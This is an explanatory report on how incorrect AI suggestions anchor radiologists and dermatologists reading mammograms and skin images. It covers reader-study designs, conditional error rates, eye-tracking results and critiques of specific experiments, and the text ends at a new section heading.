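# How Wrong AI Suggestions Sway Expert Readers, and What This Means for Human Review

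## What does it mean for an expert to be anchored by an algorithm, and how is it measured?

Some radiologists read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with software that marks suspicious areas or proposes a rating for the whole examination, but the radiologist still makes the decision. The usual argument for this arrangement is that the software flags what a tired radiologist overlooked, and the radiologist overrules the software when it is wrong. Research on anchoring and automation bias examines how well clinicians do the overruling. Researchers either show clinicians wrong suggestions or wait for a real product to make mistakes, then record how the clinicians respond.

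Suppose a radiologist is reading a mammogram that shows a small irregular mass. Working alone, she would have called it suspicious and ordered a biopsy, but the screen already shows the word "benign". She looks again, decides the edges are not so ragged after all, and agrees. The mass is cancer. Her review was meant to catch this kind of error, and she would have caught it if she hadn't seen the label.

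We need to know how often the human check also fails when the AI is wrong. This can't be calculated from the software's accuracy and the radiologists' own accuracy alone. Suppose the software errs on 5 cases in 100 and radiologists working alone err on 10 in 100. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1 case in 200. If radiologists using the software are instead wrong on six in ten of the cases where it is wrong, both are wrong on 3 cases in 100, six times as many.

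### What readers decide, and how researchers score it

Most of the evidence comes from reader studies, experiments in which several clinicians judge the same set of cases and the researchers already know the true answers. In mammography, clinicians usually record their judgment as a category on BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), a standard scale from the American College of Radiology (ACR). Each category carries a recommendation about what to do next. The ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) gives the main categories as follows.

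| Category | Meaning | Next step | Likelihood of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative | Routine screening | Essentially 0% |
| 2 | Benign | Routine screening | Essentially 0% |
| 3 | Probably benign | Follow-up at six months, or continued surveillance | Above 0%, up to 2% |
| 4 | Suspicious | Tissue diagnosis | 2% to under 95% |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of malignancy | Tissue diagnosis | 95% or more |

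BI-RADS also has an "incomplete" category for examinations that need more images or older ones for comparison, and a category 6 for cancers already confirmed by biopsy. The 2025 edition kept the overall structure of the categories (Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues, 2026, *BI-RADS v2025*), so results from older experiments still apply.

Not every wrong category harms the patient. If a reader assigns category 2 when the correct category is 1, the patient returns to routine screening either way, but if the correct category is 4, the patient misses a needed biopsy. Some experiments count every wrong category as an error, while others count only errors that would change the patient's care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with doctors in training, took the second approach, grouping categories 1 and 2 together and 4 and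 5 together, and keeping 3 separate. Error rates from the two scoring methods are not directly comparable.

When the question is whether a patient has cancer, researchers report sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test catches, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. An AI suggestion that wrongly calls a cancer benign can lower sensitivity, and one that wrongly calls a healthy breast suspicious can lower specificity. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomized more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI support. Sensitivity was 73.8% with ordinary reading and 80.5% with AI support, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. AI support helped on average, but it could still have done harm in the cases where the software was wrong.

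### Anchoring and automation bias

In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* described anchoring, in which people estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting away from it, typically not far enough. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen the number 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not weaken the effect.

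The wheel carried no information, whereas a decent algorithm's output is evidence, so a radiologist who moves some way toward it is behaving sensibly. Psychologists measure how far experts move with the weight of advice, which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it outright. Moving toward the suggestion becomes a problem in AI-wrong cases, where the suggestion is incorrect, because the same sensible habit then leads the reader away from the truth.

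The concept of automation bias comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. It originally described people saving effort by following an automated suggestion instead of examining the evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In an error of commission, a person follows an automated instruction without checking it against other available information, or even though that information contradicts it.

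Her first experiment shows the difference in practice. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping a symbol on target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that prompted them when something needed a response, and they knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were completely reliable. Over 100 events, the aid failed to give a needed prompt six times. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the gauges or the map contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. The group with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against about 84, so the overall score alone would not have revealed these errors.

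In radiology, an error of omission occurs when the software leaves a cancer unmarked and the reader then misses it. The radiologist in the opening example made an error of commission, because she accepted an explicit wrong answer shown on the screen. Both errors end in a missed cancer, and with some products they are hard to distinguish, because an examination with no marks in effect amounts to a finding that nothing is there.

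Anchoring and automation bias are different in theory. An anchored radiologist may study the image carefully and still give an answer too close to the suggestion, whereas a radiologist with automation bias, in the original sense, has stopped studying it. In a spreadsheet of results, both appear as a case, a wrong suggestion and a final answer that matches it, which is the main reason so many papers treat the terms as interchangeable. Another reason is that the definitions have changed over time. In 2023 Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, defined automation bias as a propensity to favor suggestions from automated systems, which is broad enough to include anchoring. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement from several radiology societies, defines it as a tendency to over-rely on such systems. Rosbach, Ammeling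 and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, regard anchoring as a facet of automation bias and rightly criticize the field's inconsistent terminology.

Eye-tracking can help distinguish readers who check less when using AI from those who look carefully but are still swayed by it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, described an experiment in which readers looked less, and for less time, at cancers that the AI had missed. This is evidence of reduced checking that final answers alone could not have provided. The distinction matters less for safety, since a patient with a missed cancer is no better off if the radiologist looked carefully. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because telling people to look more carefully does little for those who already do.

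### Three ways to run the experiment

In the simplest design, AI-first, the reader sees the suggestion before forming a judgment. Dratsch and colleagues used this design in an experiment where 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had attached a wrong BI-RADS category to 12 of the last 40 mammograms. These were planted errors, as opposed to the natural errors a working product makes. AI-first most closely resembles software that displays its result as soon as the image opens, and it captures every way a suggestion can cause harm, including when the reader barely looks at the image. On its own, it doesn't show what the same reader would have answered without the software.

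Human-first designs solve this problem. The reader commits to an answer, sees the suggestion, and may then revise. Psychologists who study advice call this a judge-advisor system. Because both answers come from one person looking at one image in one sitting, the researcher can see when a correct answer changes to a wrong one. The share of correct first answers that change this way is called the switch-to-wrong rate (s). The design is less realistic, however, because the reader finishes searching the image before seeing a suggestion that could discourage the search, which leaves little opportunity for errors of omission. A person who has just written "suspicious" may also feel some need to stand by it. For both reasons, human-first experiments probably understate the influence of software that shows its answer from the start.

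The remaining option is to have the same readers judge the same cases in two sessions, one with AI and one without, separated by a gap (the wash-out period) long enough for memories of individual images to fade. Rosbach and colleagues used a gap of two weeks for their pathologists. *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* (Dang, Chazard and colleagues, 2022), in which twelve radiologists read 314 mammograms, used four weeks. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used six. This design keeps the natural workflow of AI-first and adds the baseline it lacks, which is each reader's judgment without AI.

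Comparing experts' answers without and with AI has two weaknesses. First, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues ran the session without AI first, as did Rosbach and colleagues, so the effect of the AI is mixed up with anything else that changed between sessions, such as practice with the task. Second, people who judge a hard image twice sometimes give different answers even without AI, so a change from a correct answer to a wrong one may or may not be due to the AI's suggestion. These random changes run in both directions, so they mostly cancel out in totals over many readings. They don't cancel out in counts of correct answers that became wrong, because those counts leave out the changes for the better.

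### The two numbers, b and q

This report relies mainly on two error rates, both measured only on cases where the AI is wrong. The unaided error rate, b, is how often readers get these cases wrong without seeing the AI's output. The conditional error probability, q, is how often their final answers on the same cases are wrong after they see it. The relevant rate for safety is q, and how much of q the software caused depends on the difference between q and b.

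*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a small experiment in which nine readers judged 20 brain scans twice, once with AI marks and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated these scans "unremarkable", the lowest rating for suspicion, in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. If any higher rating counts as an error, a strict standard, their error rate was 11 in 30 (b = 37%) without AI and 23 in 30 (q = 77%) with it. Very experienced readers rated the scans "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings both times, so b and q were each 37%.

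Those very experienced readers failed to clear 37% of the scans on which the AI had raised a false alarm, but the AI apparently did not cause these errors. A researcher who saw only the session with AI might have attributed all of them to automation bias. The 2026 simulation with doctors in training used this kind of rule, classifying any answer that matched the AI's incorrect suggestion as automation bias. Some of those doctors would presumably have reached the same wrong answer without the AI.

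The choice of denominator also affects the reported rate. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, and report an automation bias rate of 7%. This is a valid statistic, but it is not q and shouldn't be compared directly with the 77%. They counted the times a correct unaided estimate changed to a wrong one when the AI prediction was wrong, then divided by all the readings with AI, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If the AI had been wrong on a fifth of the readings, for example, the same count would be 35% of the readings where such an error was possible.

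In the mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The 79.7% is the score of readers who had just been shown the right answer, and their unaided score may well have been lower. If so, the gap between 79.7% and 19.8% combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. The most common confusion is to treat 79.7% as the unaided score, and summaries often describe the whole gap as a fall caused by wrong advice.

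The two percentages also appear to come from different images. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, describes the images as identical under right and wrong advice, but the mammography paper's abstract describes a single set of 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a wrong category attached. If those 12 were harder to read than the other 28, some of the gap reflects that difficulty. The concern is greater with natural errors, because the images an algorithm gets wrong may often be unclear ones that a human would also find hard to read.

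The experiment measured q, the error rate with wrong suggestions, at about 80% for the inexperienced radiologists and 54.5% for the very experienced, with exact BI-RADS categories as the standard. It did not measure b, the error rate on the same mammograms without any suggestion. If the inexperienced group's b on those 12 mammograms were 25%, the wrong advice would account for most of their errors, but if it were 70%, the advice would account for rather few. The lower figure seems much closer to the truth, since the researchers planted the errors and had no obvious reason to reserve them for the hardest images. That is still a guess, because the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, that they had not compared reading with the system to reading without it.

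## What happens when mammogram readers are shown a wrong suggestion?

Sánchez calls the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. The researchers built an interface that looked like a new AI product but had no working AI behind it. The radiologists watched it load each mammogram, appear to evaluate it, and return a BI-RADS category with a heatmap, a colored overlay on the parts of the image that had supposedly led to the result. The category was correct for all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

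The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The last column is the average of the two scores, weighted by the number of right (28) and wrong (12) suggestions.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | All 40 mammograms (calculated) |
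|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

A person who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. On average, the two less experienced groups did worse than that, and the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, did only slightly better. All three groups rejected nearly one in five of the right suggestions and failed to correct most of the wrong ones.

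The scoring required the exact category, so it counted some errors that would not have changed anyone's care, and the radiologists' review could still have been useful to patients. A radiologist could also get one of the 12 wrong by choosing a category that was neither correct nor the one suggested, so the inexperienced group, with its 80% error rate, followed the wrong suggestions at most 80% of the time.

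The direction of the error mattered for less experienced radiologists. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0 on the experimenters' bias score, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones. The inexperienced group was also less confident in its own ratings than the other groups, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*. An unsure radiologist may find it hard to dismiss a false warning of cancer.

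Sánchez says the experiment has strong internal validity but warns against applying its figures to practice, because the readers were responding to a simulated product. The praise seems too generous. The experiment shows convincingly that radiologists answer very differently after right and wrong suggestions, but it included no unaided readings, so it can't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did.

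### Other experiments with planted errors

The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions might have been harder to read than the other 28, which could have skewed these results. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the 2026 simulation with doctors in training, avoids this problem. Each of its 15 cases had two versions, one with a correct AI estimate of cancer risk and one with a wrong estimate. The researchers randomly assigned the 20 residents to one of two sets, so every case came with a correct estimate for some residents and a wrong one for others.

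ChatGPT-4 Turbo generated the cases, which were written descriptions with no images. Two radiologists checked and edited them and agreed on the right answers. The wrong risk estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, with a median of 41.

Residents in their first three years chose the right management (biopsy, follow-up and so on) in 77.3% of cases with a right estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. In the cancer cases, they were right 23 times out of 25 with a right estimate and 12 times out of 25 with a wrong one. Wrong estimates barely affected residents in their fourth and fifth years, who chose correctly in 90.7% of cases with a right estimate and 89.3% with a wrong one. These senior residents also seem to have recognized the wrong estimates. They rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5, with a median of 5 for the right ones and 1 for the wrong ones,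 while the junior residents' medians were 4 and 3.

Wrong suggestions barely swayed the fourth-year residents but misled radiologists with 15 years of practice, probably because the tasks differed. The residents read written cases, which already told them that there was, say, an irregular mass with ragged edges. They only had to apply the BI-RADS rules, which an advanced resident knows, and a low risk estimate plainly contradicts such a description. A radiologist looking at a mammogram must first decide whether the edges are ragged. The residents also filled in an anonymous online form without supervision, so some may have looked things up or taken longer than a clinic would allow. Their resistance is therefore weak evidence of how they would do with images.

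The paper also reports that residents who chose the right category often then chose the wrong management, and that the reverse was rare. Its own totals contradict this. When shown wrong estimates, residents chose the right management 101 times in 150 and the right category only 93 times, so they must have paired the right management with a wrong category more often than the reverse.

Bad advice can also affect readers who keep their original answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), residents read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI output. They sometimes changed a category because the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than their own first judgment. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more. If a resident and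 the AI make the same mistake, the resident may become more confident in the wrong answer and less likely to ask a colleague.

*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) included reading without AI, which the Dratsch experiment and the residents' simulation did not. Six breast radiologists at one center, two each with low, medium and high experience, read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read first without AI, then with AI, and then with AI plus heatmaps. The AI was real this time, but the researchers shifted 30% of its suggestions without telling the radiologists, each by only one BI-RADS-like category to keep the errors plausible.

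The experiment tested both common orders, showing the AI's suggestion either before or after the radiologists formed their own first impression. When the altered suggestion came first, the radiologists followed it 65 times out of 180 (36.1%), as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports. When it came second, they changed a correct first impression to match it 61 times out of 180 (33.9%). Adding heatmaps roughly halved both rates.

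The 180 cases appear to be individual readings. Thirty percent of the 200 mammograms, or 60, were altered, and six radiologists reading all 60 makes 360 readings, or 180 in each order if split evenly. Each pair of radiologists would then have 60 AI-first readings, which fits the rates by experience. The least experienced pair followed the wrong suggestion in 41.7% of AI-first cases (25 of 60) and the most experienced pair in 30.0% (18 of 60). That leaves 22 of 60, about 37%, for the middle pair.

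So the denominators appear to include every altered case, even those the radiologist would have got wrong anyway. This matters most in the human-first cases, because a radiologist whose first impression was wrong had no correct answer to give up. Reading alone, the radiologists were right on 86.2% of the mammograms with unaltered suggestions. If their first impressions on the altered cases were about as good, roughly 155 of the 180 were correct to begin with, and the radiologists switched to a wrong answer in 61 of those 155, or 39%.

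The conditional error probability, q, also counts any of the roughly 25 cases with a wrong first impression that the radiologists didn't correct. Depending on how many they corrected, q would be between 34% and 48% in the human-first cases. In the AI-first cases it was at least 36%, since some radiologists presumably gave wrong answers that didn't match the suggestion.

These rates are well below the 54.5% to 80% error rates in the Dratsch experiment. One plausible reason is that Dratsch and colleagues counted every wrong category, while the Milan group counted only answers that went along with the altered suggestion. Other plausible reasons are that the Milan group's six readers were all breast specialists, had already read every mammogram once without help, and had not been given ten perfect suggestions at the start to build their trust.

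Seeing the AI first or second made surprisingly little difference, only four cases in 180. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, a 2026 commentary by Pesapane, advises radiologists to form their own reading before opening the AI output and calls this the least demanding protection against anchoring. But it doesn't appear to have helped much in Pesapane's own experiment, possibly because the altered suggestions concerned how to classify a mammogram. Finishing the search first should help more when the danger is that the radiologist never notices the cancer.

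Half of the women in this experiment had cancer, so many altered suggestions may have moved between categories 4 and 5, which would not have changed the patient's care. The researchers describe the work as a controlled demonstration, not an estimate of how often this happens in screening.

### When a real product makes the mistake

The errors that software makes naturally may fall on mammograms that are also hard for people, so measuring their effect requires a comparison with unaided reading. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) made this comparison in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*. CAD is an older generation of software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. The researchers gave 60 cases to 20 British film readers with the software's output and to another 19 readers without it. Thirty of the cases were cancers,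 which the researchers chose so that the output was wrong for half. The readers who had the output found fewer cancers, and the gap was widest for the cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. Some of the gap could reflect differences in skill, because the two groups were made up of different people.

CAD spread widely in the United States anyway. Pesapane recounts that later research on hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the assumed benefit. The usual explanation is that the software was not good enough. According to AuntMinnieEurope, Pesapane's team argues that radiologists' over-reliance on the software's marks may have been an underrated part of the problem.

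The best recent test is the eye-tracking experiment in *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026). Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they judged the same 60 with a commercial AI product from Lunit, which marks suspicious regions and scores each from 0 to 100. The AI's errors were real, but the researchers deliberately included many of them. The set contained 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy women for whom it had raised a false alarm. In the other 32 cases, it had found 26 cancers and correctly left 6 healthy women unmarked.

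On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The typical reader found 10 of these cancers alone and only 5 or 6 with the software running. The error rate was therefore 29% without AI (b) and 61% with it (q). The readers were experienced professionals and the cancers were real, and the results without AI rule out the explanation that the images were simply too hard. The session without AI always came first, so other changes between the sessions could have contributed, but practice on the same images should have helped the readers find more cancers the second time.

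By contrast, readers did better with the AI on the 14 false alarms, even though it had marked something suspicious on each of these mammograms. Median specificity was 21% without AI and 39% with it, so the typical reader correctly cleared 3 of the 14 healthy women alone and 5 or 6 with the AI.

### Why silence misled readers and false alarms did not

The obvious explanation is that a mark gives radiologists a specific spot to check. They can look closely and decide that it's only overlapping tissue, whereas an unmarked cancer could be anywhere on the mammogram. Taib and colleagues similarly advise vendors to minimize missed cancers, because human readers may dismiss false alarms.

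This explains why a false alarm might do little harm, but not why readers did better with one than with no AI at all. There is a clue in AuntMinnie's report, which pictures a normal mammogram on which the AI had placed three marks, two scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers marked something on it for recall (calling the woman back for more tests) when they read it without AI, compared with two when they had AI.

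The researchers counted any mark with a score of 10 or more as a positive suggestion, because that was the level at which the product displayed marks. But a score of 10 out of 100 gives a reader who is worried about a spot good reason to worry less. If she then dismisses the spot, the researchers would count her as resisting a wrong suggestion, though it would be more natural to say she followed a right one. If many of the 14 false alarms had low scores like this, the improvement on false alarms may reflect the same deference that made radiologists miss cancers, so it isn't evidence that they are good at rejecting bad advice.

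A larger experiment with the same product supports this interpretation. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had three radiologists, working in pairs, read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer, and discuss any suspicious case. With AI, the radiologists' sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The AI on its own had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%, so the radiologists' results moved toward the AI's on both measures.

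After seeing the AI information, the radiologists dropped a suspicion 168 times and added one only 6 times across the two reading positions. They were right to drop it in 111 of the 168 cases, but in the other 57 the woman had cancer. After discussion, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had caught without AI and caught 16 that they had missed without it.

The radiologists had so many suspicions to drop partly because they were reading in a laboratory. When the same mammograms went through ordinary screening, the original radiologists called back about 2% of the healthy women and caught 61% of the cancers. The radiologists in the experiment, working without AI, called back a third of the healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think these radiologists had gradually sensed how many cancers were in the set and become quicker to suspect one. The software, whose threshold the researchers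 had set to match ordinary screening, then made them less suspicious.

Something similar probably happened in the British experiment, where 40 of the 60 women had cancer and unaided readers recalled most of the false-alarm cases. A reader who becomes more reluctant to recall anyone will clear more healthy women and miss more cancers, the pattern Taib and colleagues found. In everyday screening, readers recall few women even without AI, so there are fewer recalls for AI to prevent. The drop from 71% to 39% may therefore overstate the same product's effect in a clinic.

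A general reluctance to recall is unlikely to be the full explanation, though, because eye tracking found changes in how readers looked at the images only when the AI was wrong. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. The average fixation also shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, but accounts differ on which AI errors this applies to. AuntMinnie's report attributes it to the missed cancers, while the researchers' own abstract attributes it to the false alarms. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) also quotes the researchers on "a quicker, more superficial review of FP prompts", where FP stands for false positive. The shorter fixations therefore almost certainly belong to the false alarms, and there's no good evidence that fixations also shortened on the missed cancers.

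Taib and colleagues link the missed cancers to reduced search effort, but eye movements changed very little compared with the answers. Over a 25-second reading, the change in fixation rate amounts to less than one fixation, while the typical reader missed four or five more cancers out of 14. In many of these cases, readers probably looked at the cancer, felt some suspicion, and dismissed it because the software had marked nothing there. If so, this is closer to anchoring than to automation bias in the original sense.

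Hall's conclusion that false alarms are a comparatively low risk to radiologists' judgment goes too far. Even with AI, the typical reader in this experiment wrongly recalled 8 or 9 of the 14 healthy women. In the Dratsch experiment, where the software proposed an explicit category instead of a mark with a low number beside it, inexperienced radiologists were especially prone to follow suggestions that were too high.

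The simplest way for a product to miss fewer cancers is to mark more spots, but Taib and colleagues also found that marks slow readers down. The median reading took 25 seconds with no marks on the image and 34 seconds with four or more. Taib and colleagues therefore ask vendors to reduce missed cancers without adding marks, which requires a better algorithm, not just a lower threshold for marking.

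### Would a colleague's wrong opinion do the same?

Many screening programs already have two radiologists read each mammogram, and in some of them the second can see the first one's assessment. If radiologists defer to a colleague's mistakes as much as to an AI's, then these experiments partly measure the ordinary effect of hearing another opinion. Information that doesn't come from AI can also mislead radiologists. In *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022) found that radiologists can overlook breast cancer when they have earlier diagnostic information about the case.

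*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human opinions directly. Four radiologists reviewed the mammograms of 220 women after a first reader had marked them. The researchers chose at random whether the first reader was another radiologist or a commercial AI, and whether to tell the reviewing radiologist which it was. Marks from both kinds of reader looked the same.

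The second readers were more critical of the AI than of a human first reader. After accounting for whether the first opinion was correct, their odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI. Most of the difference came from the second readers rejecting the AI's false alarms. Part of the reason may be that some of these false alarms were easy to recognize. The second readers corrected 29 of 46 false alarms over harmless coarse calcium deposits, which an experienced colleague would rarely have marked, but only 9 of 42 over benign masses, which look more like cancer. Knowing who had done the first reading also helped, raising the share of corrected errors from 13.6% to 19.1%.

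Although second readers were more skeptical of the AI, final decisions were correct less often after an AI first reading (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%). This was because, at the threshold the researchers had chosen, the AI raised more false alarms than the second readers could correct.

The second readers also often failed to catch missed cancers, whether a human or AI had missed them first. Human and AI first readers together missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second reader missed it too in 32 of them (62%). The second reader repeated a false alarm in 201 of 394 readings (51%). These shares include errors the second readers would have made anyway, which can't be separated out because they never read without a first opinion, and cancers that one reader misses tend to be hard for the next. Still, the 62% is close to the 61% in the British experiment, where the wrong opinion came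 only from software.

### The same habits when the AI is right

All of these experiments included far more AI errors than a working product should make. At least 30% of suggestions were wrong in the Dratsch and Pesapane experiments, and 47% were wrong in the British one. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, tested AI support on cases that weren't chosen to make it fail. Twelve radiologists from ten institutions read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, with and without AI.

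The readers were more accurate with AI, and their area under the curve (AUC) rose from 0.93 to 0.97. AUC is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is perfect. Sensitivity was 81.7% without AI and 87.2% with it, and specificity was 89.0% and 91.1%, but neither difference was statistically significant on its own.

Eye tracking in this experiment showed that the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast area with AI, down from 11.1% without it. They also spent longer looking at the cancer, 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and it is when the AI has marked the right spot. But when the AI has marked the wrong spot or nothing, searching this way draws attention away from the cancer.

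A product can therefore improve readers' average performance while making them much worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers and readers' sensitivity on those cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in the British experiment. Overall sensitivity would drop by 3.2 points, which a gain of about 3.6 points on the other 90% of cancers would offset. A hospital that tracked only the total number of cancers found would notice no change, even though its radiologists were catching little more than half as many of the cancers the AI missed as before.

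## What happens when doctors diagnosing skin disease are shown a wrong suggestion?

Dermatology experiments test whether a wrong AI diagnosis leads doctors to abandon a correct one. This is narrower than what the mammography experiments tested, because a radiologist can also miss a cancer by never looking at it. That rarely happens with photographs of skin, since the suspicious spot is usually in the middle of the picture and the doctor only has to name it. Researchers can also recruit hundreds of readers online, and they usually collect an unaided diagnosis before showing the AI's, which gives them the baseline that the Dratsch experiment lacked.

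Wrong AI suggestions lowered accuracy in these experiments by amounts ranging from more than 20 percentage points among lay people to almost zero among primary care physicians. Much of that range comes from how the researchers set up and scored the experiments, so it is weaker evidence about expertise than it seems.

### A gain that turned into a loss

The best-known experiment is *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), by Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and a large international group. They trained a neural network to sort pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses. Three were cancers or early forms of cancer, including melanoma, and four were benign, including ordinary moles. The network was right on 80.3% of a standard test set.

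In the main experiment, 302 raters from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, diagnosed images on a website designed for phones. They diagnosed each image first alone and then with help. When they saw the network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Seeing only the probability that the lesion was malignant did not improve accuracy, presumably because it doesn't show which of the seven diagnoses is most likely. Raters averaged 5.6 seconds for an unaided answer and 4.6 seconds with the seven probabilities.

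In an extension with 155 raters, the researchers altered the network's output for the first time. For images the network had diagnosed correctly, they switched the probabilities so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis ranked first. Compared with unaided diagnosis, the median rater gained 9.5 percentage points with the unaltered output and lost 6.3 points with the altered output.

The loss is smaller than the paper's reputation suggests. If these raters were initially right about roughly 64% of the altered images, as in the main experiment, a net loss of 6 points means they lost about one correct answer in ten. However, some raters may have lost far more than the median, and the experiment used very few altered images. Each test contained seven images with untouched output and two with altered output, alongside some photographs from a different part of the project. A rater's score on two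 images can't fall by 6.3 points, so the typical rater presumably took the test several times.

The study also included few experts. Only 14 of the 155 raters had used a dermatoscope (a lighted magnifier for examining skin) for more than ten years, and 65 had used one for less than a year. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that faulty AI can mislead clinicians at every level, including experts. That is plausible given the mammography results, but 14 people looking at a few altered images each are too small a sample to show how often experts are misled.

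How the researchers created the errors could have made the effect look larger or smaller. Images that the network classified correctly were probably easier than average, so raters started with more right answers than they would have with natural errors, and could change more of them to wrong ones. The switch also gave the wrong diagnosis the network's confidence in the right one, and it could move the right diagnosis to the bottom of the list. The low ranking matters because, when the network's top diagnosis differed from theirs, raters in the main experiment typically kept their own only if the network ranked it second or third.

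A random wrong diagnosis is often implausible. When a network errs, it tends to confuse lesions that look alike, whereas a random switch might label an ordinary mole as a vascular lesion, which a dermatologist can dismiss at a glance. The loss in the skin experiment might have been larger if the errors had been more believable, like the one-category shifts in Pesapane's mammography experiment.

Not all of the lost accuracy would have harmed patients. The researchers scored the exact diagnosis, so a rater who switched from one benign diagnosis to another counted as misled. If all seven diagnoses were equally common among the altered images, about four in ten random switches would not have changed whether the lesion was called benign or malignant.

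### What confident experts did

In the main experiment, experts changed their answers less often when they had been confident in them. Tschandl and colleagues counted an answer as confident if the rater gave it faster than his or her own average. When experts disagreed with the network's top diagnosis, they changed 29.8% of their confident answers and 53.9% of the others. Only 15 raters in the experiment had more than ten years' experience, so both figures are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of 14% to 45% and 33% to 75%.

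The 29.8% includes some changes that were corrections, because the experts saw the network's genuine output, so it isn't the rate at which confident experts accept an AI's errors. The experts' overall scores suggest how many changes were corrections. When the experts were confident, the AI lowered their accuracy by only 0.7 points, so they must have spoiled about one right answer for every wrong answer they corrected. When they weren't confident, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points, so they clearly corrected more answers than they spoiled.

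Tschandl and colleagues infer that experts who are sure of a diagnosis should ignore the AI or not consult it. On these figures, following that advice would have lost nothing and would have kept confident experts from giving up right answers. The advice is weak because it relies on speed as the measure of confidence. A fast answer may come from an expert who recognizes the lesion immediately or from one who is rushing, who most needs a check. The researchers also did not report whether confident experts resisted the planted errors, which would have been the most direct test of the advice.

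### Dermatologists who mostly ignored the AI

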